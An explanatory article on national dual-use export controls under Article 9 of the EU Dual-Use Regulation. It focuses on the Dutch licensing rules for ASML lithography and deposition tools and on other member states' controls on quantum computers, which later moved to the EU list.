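# Article 9 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation and Dutch export controls on chipmaking tools

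## How EU law lets one member state control an export by itself

Dual-use items are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Companies in the European Union need a licence to export many of them, and normally the same list of items applies in all 27 member states. Since September 2023, the Netherlands has also required licences for advanced chipmaking equipment that is not on that list. It did so under Article 9 of the EU's export control law, which allows a member state to add items of its own. The Dutch requirement mainly affects two Dutch companies: ASML, whose machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and ASM International, whose machines build up very thin films on them.

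The relevant law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), or the Dual-Use Regulation. Export controls under it are normally common to the whole EU, and Article 9 is an exception. The EU's treaties make trade with outside countries a matter for the EU as a whole, and the Regulation is based on the treaty article for that common commercial policy. Sellers could also avoid separate national controls, because goods cross borders inside the EU without customs checks. If France required a licence for a machine and Spain did not, a French seller could truck it to Barcelona and ship it from there.

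The EU leaves licensing to national authorities. An exporter applies for a licence, which the Regulation calls an "authorisation", in the member state where it is established. That state's authority decides on the application and must weigh international commitments, sanctions, its own country's foreign and security policy, and the risk that the goods end up with someone else. Any licence it grants is valid throughout the EU.

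### Annex I and the groups behind it

The common list is Annex I of the Regulation. It has ten categories of entries, most of them with technical thresholds. An exporter whose product meets an entry needs a licence to send it anywhere outside the EU, even if nobody suspects the buyer of wrongdoing. Exports also include emailing controlled software or design data to someone outside the EU, or describing controlled technology to them over the phone.

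The Commission updates Annex I, but Article 17 ties changes to commitments that member states have accepted in international export control groups. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists four main ones: the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons), the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement. The important one for chips and computers is Wassenaar, a group of 42 states that agrees by consensus which arms and dual-use items to control. Its decisions have no legal force until a government writes them into its own law. The EU itself belongs only to the Australia Group and observes the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so at Wassenaar it depends on what its member states agree to.

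Changing the list this way takes time. After the groups decide, the Commission drafts an amendment (a "delegated act"), and Parliament and the Council then have two months to object. The Commission used this power seven times between September 2021 and December 2025, six times to revise the list and once to remove Russia from the simplified licences. The latest revision came into force on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the customs software company AEB. It follows decisions that three of the groups made in 2025 and some extra commitments that EU states accepted within Wassenaar, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Even when everyone agrees, about a year can pass before a new entry takes effect, and under a consensus rule a single state can block an entry altogether.

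### Article 9, paragraph by paragraph

Under Article 9(1), a member state "may prohibit or impose an authorisation requirement on" exports of dual-use items outside Annex I. Its reasons must concern either public security, which includes preventing terrorism, or human rights.

A member state can either ban an export or require a licence for it. The Netherlands requires licences. Lithuania bans a long list of goods, from ball bearings to integrated circuits, from leaving by road through its border crossings with non-EU countries. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), a summary of national measures that the Commission published on 8 May 2026, lists this ban. A state can also limit a control to certain destinations, as Italy does for small aircraft engines bound for Armenia, Iran, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan.

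A member state has less freedom in its reasons for a control than in the form the control takes. It may not impose one to protect a domestic industry or to gain leverage in a trade dispute. But the Regulation does not define "public security", so the government that wants the control makes at least the first judgement about whether that ground applies.

Under paragraphs 2 and 3, a state that adopts a measure must notify the Commission and the other member states "without delay" and give its precise reasons. If the measure is a national control list (a state's own list of items outside Annex I), it must also describe the items. The same duties apply to every later amendment. Because notification comes after adoption, there is no vote, no Commission approval and no waiting period.

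The Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on coordination of national control lists* (2025) encourages states to share their risk assessments and draft lists before adoption. Eight of its fifteen paragraphs contain the words "on a voluntary basis", and a state that receives comments should consider them but may still adopt the list. Some sharing does happen. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026), a page from its register of EU documents, shows that a courtesy translation of a planned Flemish control under Article 9(1) was circulating in January 2026.

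Paragraph 4 says the Commission must publish two things. The first is the measures that states notify, which it must publish in the C series of the Official Journal, the series for information and notices. The information note of May 2026 does this. The second is a compilation of the national control lists in force, which it must publish in all the official languages and update whenever a state amends its list. The compilation matters more legally because of Article 10.

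Before 2021, the EU's common control list was based exclusively on the international groups, but some national measures were not. French orders on exports of certain helicopters and of tear gas date from July 2014, and the information note still lists them under Article 9. The trade newsletter Washington Tariff & Trade Letter therefore goes too far in describing EU controls before 2021 as based exclusively on those groups. The bigger change in 2021 was that one member state could build on another's list.

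### Controls that depend on the buyer's purpose

Article 9 is not the only way to control something outside Annex I. Article 4 covers unlisted items too, and lawyers often call it a "catch-all" because it can apply to any dual-use item at all. What triggers it is the intended use. An exporter needs a licence if the authority has told it that the goods are or may be intended for one of three things:

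- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them
- a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo
- parts for military items that someone exported from a member state without permission

An exporter who knows of such a use must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. A member state may also extend the licence requirement to exporters who have grounds to suspect such a use. According to the information note's table, sixteen states have done so at least in part, and the Netherlands is not one of them.

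Suppose a commercial chip factory wants a lithography machine to make phone processors. Unless something links the order to a weapons programme or an embargoed military user, Article 4 is poorly suited to controlling the sale, even if a government worries about what the country could do with better chips in ten years. A list under Article 9 avoids this problem because the control applies to the machine, whoever the customer is. The exporter checks the specifications and, if they match, applies for a licence. As a result, many harmless sales need a licence too.

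### How a second state can join in

A national list covers exports from the state that adopted it. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists* puts it in just those terms. Article 10 offers the other 26 states a way to act on the same list without adopting one of their own:

1. A member state puts an item on a national control list under Article 9 and requires a licence for it.
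2. The Commission publishes that list under Article 9(4).
3. The authority in a second member state tells an exporter that the item is or may be intended for uses of concern for public security or human rights.
4. That exporter now needs a licence, and the second state's authority can grant or refuse it.

The third step is discretionary. Under Article 10, a licence "shall be required" only once an authority has informed the exporter, and no authority has to do that. Legal commentators read it the same way. When the first compilation came out, the University of Liège noted that other states "may now" require a licence.

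Article 10 combines the two approaches above. It requires a list, as Article 9 does, and a concern about the use of the particular goods, as Article 4 does, although "uses of concern" is a looser test than Article 4's three cases. Unlike Article 4, it does not require an exporter who knows about a worrying use to report it, so the authority has to find out some other way.

As worded, Article 10 also applies only where the first state requires a licence based on a list, so an outright ban like Lithuania's would not seem to trigger it.

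A second state that does act must inform its customs service without delay and, where appropriate, send details of the items and end-users to the other member states and the Commission. The other states must give that information "due consideration", but again need not do the same. If the second state refuses a licence, it must tell the Commission and all the other states.

### One machine, two routes out of the EU

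If a Dutch manufacturer sells a chip plant in China a machine that is on the Dutch list but not in Annex I, and ships it from the Netherlands, the Dutch order applies. The manufacturer needs a licence, and the Dutch authority decides whether to grant it.

Now suppose a company in Poland buys the machine, uses it for three years and then sells it to the same Chinese plant. Poland reported no Article 9 measures in the May 2026 note.

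The first leg, from the Netherlands to Poland, is a transfer within the EU, not an export. Article 11(1) requires a licence for such transfers only for the especially sensitive items in Annex IV, a shorter list that does not include this machine either. But Article 11(2) allows a member state to require a licence for other items if three conditions hold at the time of the transfer. First, the company or the authority must know that the final destination is outside the EU. Second, the export to that destination must need a licence in the state the goods are leaving (a national list under Article 9 counts), and no general or global licence may already cover it. Third, the goods must not be due to be processed or worked on in the second member state.

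Fourteen states have told the Commission that their rules allow this, though not all of them use the power. In Belgium only the Flemish Region has such a rule, and by May 2026 it had not yet applied it. The Netherlands is among the fourteen, but its rules let it require a licence only in individual cases. If the machine were only passing through the Polish company on its way to China, and the Dutch authority knew this, the authority could demand a licence before the machine left for Poland. In the example it cannot, because three years earlier nobody had a Chinese buyer in mind. The Polish company also may not know that the machine is sensitive. Sellers must include a warning about export controls in invoices and contracts when they transfer Annex I items within the EU, but this rule does not cover items on national lists.

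The second leg is an export from Poland by a Polish company, so the Dutch order does not apply to it. The Polish authority can look up the machine in the compilation, conclude that the Chinese plant's use of it is of concern, and inform the company, which then needs a Polish licence. If the authority does nothing, the machine may leave without a licence unless Article 4 applies.

The Dutch government has limited recourse. Under Article 14(2), a member state that sees a threat to its essential security interests can ask another not to grant a licence, or to revoke one. The two then consult for up to ten working days, and the result is not binding. The procedure also applies only when a licence has been requested or granted. If Poland does not require a licence, Dutch officials could ask it to, but Article 10 does not oblige Poland to agree.

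The law is less clear if the Dutch manufacturer stores the machine in Poland and exports it from there itself. Under Article 12 a Dutch company applies for licences in the Netherlands, and under Article 14(1) the Dutch authority would have to consult Poland, whose objections would bind it. But neither article determines whether the Dutch list covers a machine exported from Poland, and the Finnish ministry's description of national lists suggests that it would not.

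This gap probably matters little in practice for the largest lithography machines, because few companies can buy them and they are hard to move and reinstall without the maker's help. Smaller tools and second-hand equipment seem easier to reroute.

### How many states use Article 9

The two publications under Article 9(4) give very different impressions of how common national controls are. In the information note of 8 May 2026, 19 of the 27 member states report having additional controls under Article 9(1). The eight that report none are Belgium, Greece, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia.

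Only nine of the 19 states report controls on actual goods: Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden. The entries for the other ten describe a legal power but list no controlled items. Under Denmark's, for example, exports outside Annex I "may be subject to authorisation or prohibited" by administrative order. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary, Austria, Romania and Slovenia have similar entries. Luxembourg's also requires exporters who suspect a security or human rights problem to tell the government.

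The compilation is smaller still. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) reported on 7 July that the new edition had lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Finland is the only addition since the first edition, of 20 October 2023, which had lists from the Netherlands and Spain (VATupdate, *Trade controls the European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists*, 2023).

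Part of the difference arises because the information note covers every kind of national measure, including dormant powers and bans, while the compilation covers only control lists in force. National lists can also shrink, because Article 9 applies only to items outside Annex I, and a national control becomes redundant when the Commission adds the item to that common list. Finland reports that the November 2025 revision of Annex I superseded all but four of its national entries, one of them only in part.

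This does not explain why Germany is not among the three contributors that Lester names. The information note prints several pages of German entries, with control codes and technical thresholds, for chipmaking equipment, quantum computers and many other items. These entries are a national control list in the ordinary sense. A likely explanation is that the compilation reflects what each government notifies as a "national control list", a term the Regulation does not define.

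It is unclear whether this matters legally. Article 10 requires a list that the Commission has published "pursuant to Article 9(4)", and the information note cites Article 9(4) as one of its legal bases. Another member state could therefore argue that the German list already qualifies. But commentators, including Lester, connect Article 10 only with the compilation.

The answer does not affect the Dutch equipment. The information note gives only the title of the Dutch order, but the compilation contains the order's list, which covers lithography, deposition, etching and measuring equipment and the related software and technology.

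## Which chipmaking tools the Dutch order covers

On 8 March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the Netherlands would put some chipmaking equipment on a national control list. Her letter, *Wapenexportbeleid* (Tweede Kamer, 2023), named two technologies. One was the most advanced immersion DUV lithography, which prints chip patterns with deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. The other was deposition, which adds thin films to a wafer. Schreinemacher gave three aims for export controls on chip technology:

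- keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted uses, such as military use or weapons of mass destruction
- avoiding unwanted strategic dependencies in the long term
- keeping the Netherlands' technological leadership

Schreinemacher would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement and promised to submit proposals there. But she thought consensus unlikely, because Russia, a member, could block them. She also doubted that other EU states would quickly copy a Dutch list, since only a few countries have this equipment. The government had chosen the items as precisely as it could ("surgically", in her word) to avoid disrupting supply chains needlessly.

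The order appeared in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, on 30 June 2023 as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), and took effect on 1 September. Its legal basis is Article 4 of the Besluit strategische goederen (Strategic Goods Decree), which gives the trade minister the power that Article 9 leaves to member states. The minister can therefore change the list by order, without a new act of parliament. The order applies to every destination outside the EU. The government called it "country-neutral" in its English announcement, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023).

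The ministry argued in the explanatory note that the listed equipment makes chips with an advanced architecture, which can contribute crucially to advanced weapons. It said the government therefore needed to check the end user and end use before a machine left the country. It added that uncontrolled exports could have "other, significant implications" for Dutch and allied security in the long term, but did not specify them.

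It expected 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year after that. It estimated that the paperwork would cost all companies together a one-off €188,000 to €334,000, plus €20,000 to €54,000 a year. These figures leave out any sales that companies might lose if a licence is refused. An immersion lithography machine sells for tens of millions of euros, so even 20 applications can involve a lot of trade.

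### Do the aims count as public security?

The letter's third aim, technological leadership, sounds more like industrial policy than public security. A critic could argue that if the Netherlands withholds its best machines partly to keep Dutch companies ahead, it is using a security exception for commercial purposes, in an area of trade policy that belongs to the EU.

The EU's Court of Justice has read the exception broadly. On 17 October 1995 it decided two German cases under an older export regulation that also had a public security exception. In Werner, the German authorities had refused a licence for a vacuum induction furnace bound for Libya. In Leifer, prosecutors had charged several people with supplying chemical plant and products to Iraq without licences. The Court held that public security includes a state's external security, and that a serious disturbance to foreign relations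 or the peaceful coexistence of nations can threaten that security. It also accepted that an authority may ask the exporter to prove the goods are for civilian use. National measures still have to be proportionate.

The first Dutch aim fits this reading fairly easily. A lithography machine is further removed from a weapon than a chemical plant is, because someone still has to make the chips and build them into a missile or a drone. But the Court left national authorities some discretion in judging such risks. The second aim, avoiding dependencies, fits if the government can connect it to security, for example by showing that Dutch or allied armed forces might otherwise have to buy their chips from a rival state. The unexplained "other implications" in the 2023 note may refer to something like this.

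Campus Oil (1984) is more relevant to technological leadership than Werner and Leifer, neither of which was about the exporter's competitive position. Ireland had required importers of petroleum products to buy part of their supply from a state-owned refinery. The Court accepted that public security could justify this, and added that a measure justified by security could also serve economic goals. By the same reasoning, the Dutch list may lawfully help ASML stay ahead, provided that security alone would justify the list.

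The Dutch government can also reply that the order does not depend on the third aim, leadership. The explanatory note cites the exceptional Dutch position in the chip supply chain as a reason why the measure is proportionate, but does not give leadership as a goal. By May 2026 the government no longer included that aim in its account of its policy. Answering parliamentary questions in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, listed only non-proliferation and the prevention of unwanted end use, and called national security decisive. A licence requirement also puts ASML's sales at risk, which would be unusual for a protectionist measure.

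This makes the list fairly easy to defend. Individual licence decisions may be easier to challenge, because Schreinemacher also wrote that officials would weigh each application against all three aims. If they refused a licence only to preserve Dutch technological leadership, the exporter would have a much better case.

### The 45-nanometre limit

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and a lens projects a reduced image of the pattern onto the wafer. The order sets limits on how fine a pattern the machine can print and how accurately it can place one pattern on top of another.

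The measure of fineness is the minimum resolvable feature size (MRF). The formula is:

MRF = 0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. A wider cone prints finer detail. The aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but it can with water between the lens and the wafer, because water bends light more strongly. ASML's immersion machines use 193 nm light and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives an MRF of about 36 nm, under the order's limit of 45 nm. ASML's TWINSCAN XT:1460K, a "dry" machine without the water, uses the same light with an aperture of 0.93. Its MRF is about 52 nm, so it is outside the order.

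No dry machine with 193 nm light could meet the limit, because even a numerical aperture of 1 gives 48 nm. A machine needs an aperture of about 1.07 to reach 45 nm, so in practice the limit separates immersion machines from dry ones.

The 0.25 in the formula, called the K factor, matters as much as the limit. When the Dutch order came out, Annex I already covered lithography machines with an MRF of 45 nm or less, but it used a K factor of 0.35, which puts an immersion machine above the limit at 50 nm. The Dutch order kept the 45 nm limit but lowered the K factor to 0.25, which puts the same machine below it. A K factor of 0.25 is the theoretical best for a single exposure, so ASML's production figures for these machines, 38 to 40 nm, are slightly worse than the formula gives.

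EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nm, were already in Annex I. The 2023 order also listed machines with a wavelength below 193 nm, but this entry had no effect on EUV machines because the order applies only to equipment outside Annex I. The ministry removed the entry in September 2024.

### Overlay, and which ASML machines it catches

The ASML immersion machines below all have an aperture of 1.35, so MRF does not distinguish them. The order instead separates them by dedicated chuck overlay (DCO), which is how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one it printed earlier on the same wafer. To print features finer than a single exposure allows, chipmakers split one layer into several exposures, and small alignment errors can then ruin the chip.

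Raaijmakers described how ASML tests this in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips. The machine prints a grid of 49 marks in one exposure field, then does the same for the next layer. A sensor compares the positions of the marks in the two layers. On ASML's NXT:2050, the largest errors on the best wafers were 0.7 and 0.8 nm.

The 2023 order covered immersion machines with a maximum DCO of 1.50 nm or less. It named no models, but ASML wrote the same day in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) that it would need Dutch licences for the NXT:2000i and later immersion machines. In September 2024 the ministry added machines with a DCO above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), these were the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which had until then required American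 licences.

ASML's specifications mostly match these dates. Its *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives a DCO of 1.6 nm or less, just above the first limit. Its *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* gives 2.5 nm or less, so this older model appears to fall outside the order by a tenth of a nanometre. ASML did not mention the NXT:1965Ci in either statement.

| ASML machine | Aperture | MRF | Specified DCO | On the Dutch list from |
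|---|---|---|---|---|
| XT:1460K (dry) | 0.93 | 52 nm | not relevant | never |
| NXT:1965Ci | 1.35 | 36 nm | 2.5 nm or less | apparently never |
| NXT:1980Di | 1.35 | 36 nm | 1.6 nm or less | September 2024 |
| NXT:2000i | 1.35 | 36 nm | not on its product page | September 2023 |

ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* gives the machine's overlay as 2.5 nm, but that figure is for "cross-matching", a different test from DCO. Both of the order's limits are for DCO, so the 2.5 nm figure doesn't show that the machine is outside them.

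The way ASML applies the limits also suggests that they refer to the specified DCO, not the best a machine has achieved. When ASML (2015) announced the first shipment of the NXT:1980Di, it reported a DCO of 1.2 nm. If that result counted, the machine would have needed a Dutch licence a year earlier than it did.

### Tools that build up films

The other entries in the 2023 order mostly concern deposition. They name no companies either, but ASM International sells equipment for all three processes below.

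The first is atomic layer deposition (ALD), which builds up a film one atomic layer at a time. The order covers ALD tools for "work function metals", which set the voltage at which a transistor switches on. To be covered, a tool must be able to deposit titanium aluminium carbide, have more than one metal source, including one for aluminium, and have a source vessel designed for temperatures above 45 °C.

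Epitaxy grows a crystalline layer that continues the crystal structure of the wafer underneath. The order covers tools that do this with silicon or silicon-germanium at 685 °C or less, if they also have a chamber for cleaning the wafer surface first and keep the wafer in a vacuum or an inert gas between steps. The low temperature helps avoid heat damage to structures already on the wafer.

The "low-k" entry covers plasma tools that deposit insulation between a chip's metal wires. Material with a low dielectric constant, or k, reduces electrical interference between wires, so signals travel faster. The order covers tools that can deposit material with a k below 3.3, without leaving holes, in gaps that are less than 25 nm wide and at least as deep as they are wide.

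The order also covered EUV pellicles and the equipment for making them. A pellicle is a thin membrane that keeps dust off the mask in an EUV machine. This entry relates to ASML's technology, although a buyer needs an EUV machine to use a pellicle. Specially designed parts for any of the listed equipment also need a licence, as do the related software and technology.

### How the list grew

The amendment of September 2024, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2024), took effect the day after publication. It added the second group of immersion machines. It also gave every entry a new code, because a revision of Annex I in September 2023 had used some of the same codes for other products. The Dutch entries for production equipment now began with 3B801. The ministry expected the extension to bring nine applications at first and five a year afterwards.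 The new trade minister, Reinette Klever, said in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) that technological advances had increased the security risks of exporting these machines.

The minimum temperature for the source vessel in the atomic layer deposition (ALD) entry fell from 45 °C to 30 °C, which can only bring more tools under control. The ministry did not mention this change in its explanation.

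A much longer list followed on 1 April 2025. Reuters reported that the trade ministry described the additions as a "very limited" number of technologies, and that ASML expected no further effect on its business. But the number of equipment entries tripled, from six to eighteen. The amendment, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2025), added:

- inspection tools that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers
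- certain measuring tools that check alignment to within 0.5 nm
- seven more kinds of deposition tool, including ALD for molybdenum and ruthenium
- two kinds of cleaning tool, one of them for removing residues and copper oxide before a copper layer goes on
- equipment that raises the output of a listed immersion machine by at least 1%
- software that optimises patterns for DUV masks

The inspection limit also covers tools somewhat less advanced than those used in the leading factories. Van Gerven (2025) noted in *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list* that leading chipmakers now deal with defects below 10 nm. ASML makes both optical and electron-beam inspection tools, so this part of the list concerns it too.

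At the same time, the ministry widened the epitaxy entry by dropping the condition about a vacuum or inert gas between steps. It also added a second legal basis, Article 2(5) of the Wet strategische diensten (Strategic Services Act), which it said was for legal tidiness. The Strategic Goods Decree covers goods, and the Act covers related services, such as sending controlled software or technology abroad electronically.

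### What moved to the EU list in November 2025

On 15 November 2025 a revision of Annex I took in part of the Dutch list. Those entries therefore had to leave the national order. The Dutch amendment, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (Staatscourant, 2025), appeared nine days later and applied retroactively. It contains a table for converting the codes on existing licences, which shows where each item went:

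| Equipment | Old Dutch code | New Annex I code |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography, DCO of 1.50 nm or less | 3B801.f.5 | 3B501.f.1.b |
| Epitaxy at 685 °C or less | 3B801.a.4 | 3B501.a.4 |
| ALD of work function metals | 3B801.d.1 | 3B501.n.1.c |
| Low-k deposition in narrow gaps | 3B801.d.2 | 3B501.n.5 |
| EUV pellicles | 3B801.l | 3B501.m |

The five entries that moved to the Dual-Use Regulation all date from the original 2023 order. The thirteen equipment entries that the ministry added in September 2024 and April 2025 remained under Dutch control only. Exporters did not have to reapply for licences for the entries that moved, because Dutch customs replaced their existing licences with ones under the Regulation for the remaining term and value.

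The most important entry left on the Dutch list is 3B801.f.6, which covers immersion machines with a DCO above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. ASML's NXT:1980i falls under this entry, so it needs a licence to leave the EU from the Netherlands, but a used one resold from Poland may not need any. The similar NXT:2000i now needs a licence to leave the EU from any member state.

Similarly, the NXT:2000i is now in Annex I, but upgrade equipment that speeds it up by 1% or more is still only on the Dutch list (as 3B801.f.7).

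The November 2025 list appears to be current, with no Dutch amendment in 2026. The later revision of Annex I (20 November 2026, according to AEB's guide) may have made some of the list's thirteen remaining entries redundant.

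## National controls on quantum computers and other technology, and their move to the EU list

Spain, France, Germany and Finland have also used Article 9 to control advanced technology, requiring licences for quantum computers and related equipment. Spain was the first, in 2023, and the Netherlands added a second order for such items in December 2024. The German, Finnish and Dutch lists have the same eight limits for quantum computers and the same definitions, often word for word. In November 2025 the Commission moved most of these items to Annex I.

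### Why the lists are so similar

The shared text almost certainly came from the Wassenaar Arrangement. New entries there need consensus, and some proposals that EU states supported did not get it. ESU, the European studies unit at the University of Liège, writes that the 2025 revision of Annex I partly deals with risks on which the international groups could not all agree. The European Commission describes the problem more mildly, as "delays in decision making".

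Wassenaar's discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which members objected to which proposals. In March 2023, Schreinemacher predicted that Russia would probably be an obstacle.

A small mistake in the Finnish list suggests the same origin. Its entry for high-performance chips refers to "3.A.1.a.15.a", a code that does not exist in that list. The code follows the format of the Wassenaar list rather than that of Annex I. Someone apparently copied the entry from a Wassenaar draft without converting this reference. Governments that had already worked out the wording together could put it into national law separately.

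### Who controlled what, and when

Spain seems to have been the first member state to list quantum computers. The October 2023 compilation contained only Dutch and Spanish lists, and VATupdate reported that it included quantum computers. The Dutch list covered only chipmaking equipment at the time, so the quantum computers must have been on Spain's. The information note in the Official Journal gives dates for the French order but not for the German entries. Finland put its list in an annex to a law, which its Ministry for Foreign Affairs published in English as the *Act on the Export Control of Dual-Use Items* (2024).

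| State | Form | Date | Main items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | National list under a royal decree | 2023 | Quantum computers, chipmaking equipment |
| France | Ministerial order | 2 February 2024, amended 27 March 2025 | Quantum computers and the technology they depend on, equipment for making and testing advanced electronics |
| Finland | Act of parliament | In force 15 September 2024 | Quantum computers, high-performance chips, metal 3D printers, chipmaking equipment |
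| Netherlands | Second ministerial order | In force 1 December 2024 | Almost the same as Finland |
| Germany | Section of the national export control list | No date in the information note | Quantum computers, cooling equipment, some chipmaking equipment |

The second Dutch order, Staatscourant's *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024), had 25 entries and was separate from the order on chipmaking tools. The ministry argued that the items could make a crucial contribution to certain advanced military applications. It expected four licence applications at first and 25 a year after that, at a total yearly cost to companies of €22,000 to €29,000. The ministry also created a general licence, NL900, so that exporters would not have to apply separately for every sale to certain countries.

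The ministry did not wait for one of the fixed dates on which Dutch rules normally change, partly because other EU states had already acted and it wanted a level playing field as soon as possible. The licence requirements in those states put their companies at a disadvantage. From mid-September to the end of November 2024, for example, a Finnish company needed a licence to sell certain cooling systems to China, while a Dutch competitor did not.

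Germany's controls were narrower. Its list has no entry for high-performance chips or metal 3D printers, and its quantum entry does not apply to exports to ten countries, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom.

### How the quantum-computer entry works

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which, unlike ordinary bits, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Qubits are error-prone, so their number alone is a poor measure of what a machine can do. The entry therefore specifies both the number of qubits and the average error rate of the C-NOT gate for neighbouring pairs of qubits. The C-NOT gate is a basic operation that flips one qubit depending on the state of another.

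Under the German text (4A1906), a quantum computer needs a licence if it fits any row of this table:

| Physical qubits | C-NOT error no higher than |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.0001 |
| 100 to 199 | 0.001 |
| 200 to 349 | 0.002 |
| 350 to 499 | 0.003 |
| 500 to 699 | 0.004 |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.005 |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.006 |
| 2,000 or more | no limit |

A machine with 150 qubits and a C-NOT error of 0.0008, or about one error in 1,250 operations, needs a licence because its error is below the 0.001 limit for its size. With an error of 0.002, or one in 500, the same machine would not need a licence, but a machine with 200 qubits would.

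The limits become looser as machines grow because a large machine can combine many physical qubits into one "logical" qubit and use the extra ones to detect and correct some of its errors. The entry counts only physical qubits.

The Dutch ministry did not explain why the limits start at 34 qubits. It may be because ordinary computers can simulate small quantum computers. Each extra qubit doubles the memory needed, and a full simulation of 34 qubits takes roughly 275 gigabytes, which a large server can still hold.

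The entry counts only qubits that work to specification, that the machine can set, operate on and read out, and that it can link to any other working qubit, directly or through other qubits. The total may therefore be lower than the number a manufacturer advertises. The entry does not cover quantum annealers, even those with thousands of qubits. Annealers search for good solutions to optimisation problems by settling into a low-energy state, and do not run a program gate by gate.

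Qubit chips, control components and measuring devices also need a licence if the manufacturer specially designed them for a machine in the table.

### Cooling equipment and gate-all-around transistors

Many quantum computers work only near absolute zero (0 kelvin, or −273.15 °C). The German list therefore covers cooling systems that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at 0.1 kelvin or below for more than 48 hours. It also covers certain coolers for less extreme temperatures, amplifiers for very weak signals, chips designed to work at 4.5 kelvin or below, and equipment for testing wafers at such temperatures.

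The cooling entry applies even when the equipment has no link to quantum computing. For example, a German supplier needs a licence to send such a refrigerator to a university in India for an unrelated physics experiment.

Another entry concerns gate-all-around transistors. The gate is the part of a transistor that switches the current on and off. In this design it surrounds the channel that carries the current, which reduces leakage and helps chipmakers build smaller transistors. The entry covers the technology for developing or producing such chips, including the settings for individual manufacturing steps, so an engineer needs a licence to email those settings to a factory in China. Information for maintaining the factory's tools is exempt, and the entry does not cover finished chips, such as those used in phones.

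### Italy's engines and Lithuania's road border

Other Article 9 measures have little to do with advanced technology. Italy's decree of 10 July 2023 covers aircraft engines and parts bound for Iran and three former Soviet republics, including engines for drones and even radio-controlled models.

Lithuania's ban dates from 28 June 2023 and was amended that November. It identifies goods by customs code, without performance limits, so an old lathe and a state-of-the-art one fall under the same heading. The list includes telephones, computers, lorries and all machines for making chips. But the ban covers only road crossings out of the EU, in practice those to Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

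Both measures appear to be aimed mainly at keeping goods from Russia and, in Italy's case, Iran. They would be hard to move to Annex I because it applies to exports to every country outside the EU. If the Commission added ball bearings to it, a company would need a licence to sell them to Japan.

### Separate lists in a single market

The objection to national lists is that they divide the single market. Two companies in different member states can make the same product when only one needs a licence to export it. That company may lose the sale without any gain in security, because the customer can buy from the other. A company with factories in several states also has to check several lists. The same quantum computer was listed as 4A1906 in Germany, 4A901 in Finland and 4A906 in the Netherlands.

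The damage was probably modest for quantum computers, since the three lists set the same technical limits and differed mainly in their codes, starting dates and exempt destinations. The problem would be greater for an item that companies in several states make but only one state controls.

In a White Paper of 24 January 2024, the Commission proposed to:

- add items to Annex I that had been stuck in the international groups
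- set up a forum where senior officials could coordinate export controls
- coordinate new national lists better
- evaluate the Dual-Use Regulation early

A public consultation on the paper drew only 23 replies.

Recommendation 2025/683 followed in April 2025, after the Council of the European Union approved its annex. It encourages states to share draft lists and recommends that those that see the same risk design their lists together and, where possible, adopt them at the same time. Simultaneous adoption could have prevented the gap between the Finnish and Dutch starting dates, but Spain, France, Finland and the Netherlands had all introduced their controls by then. The Recommendation also encourages states to match the scope of their national lists to proposals in the international groups, as Germany, Finland and the Netherlands had apparently already done.

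The Commission adopted Delegated Regulation 2025/2003 on 8 September 2025, and it took effect on 15 November. It added the items to Annex I with codes in a new "500 series", such as 4A506 for quantum computers and 3A504 for cooling systems. Exporters now need a licence to ship them from any of the 27 member states, even to the ten countries that Germany had exempted. A German company that sells a listed quantum computer to Canada can probably use an existing EU general licence if it meets the conditions.

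The Netherlands repealed its whole second order from the same date, according to the Staatscourant. The ministry said that the EU revision added only two products that the Netherlands did not already control, and that it knew of no Dutch company that made or exported either.

### Did the Commission have the power to do this?

Article 17(1) lets the Commission amend Annex I in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the international groups, but Wassenaar had not adopted the disputed items. The Commission addressed this in one sentence of the preamble to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). It says that the member states reported on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items.

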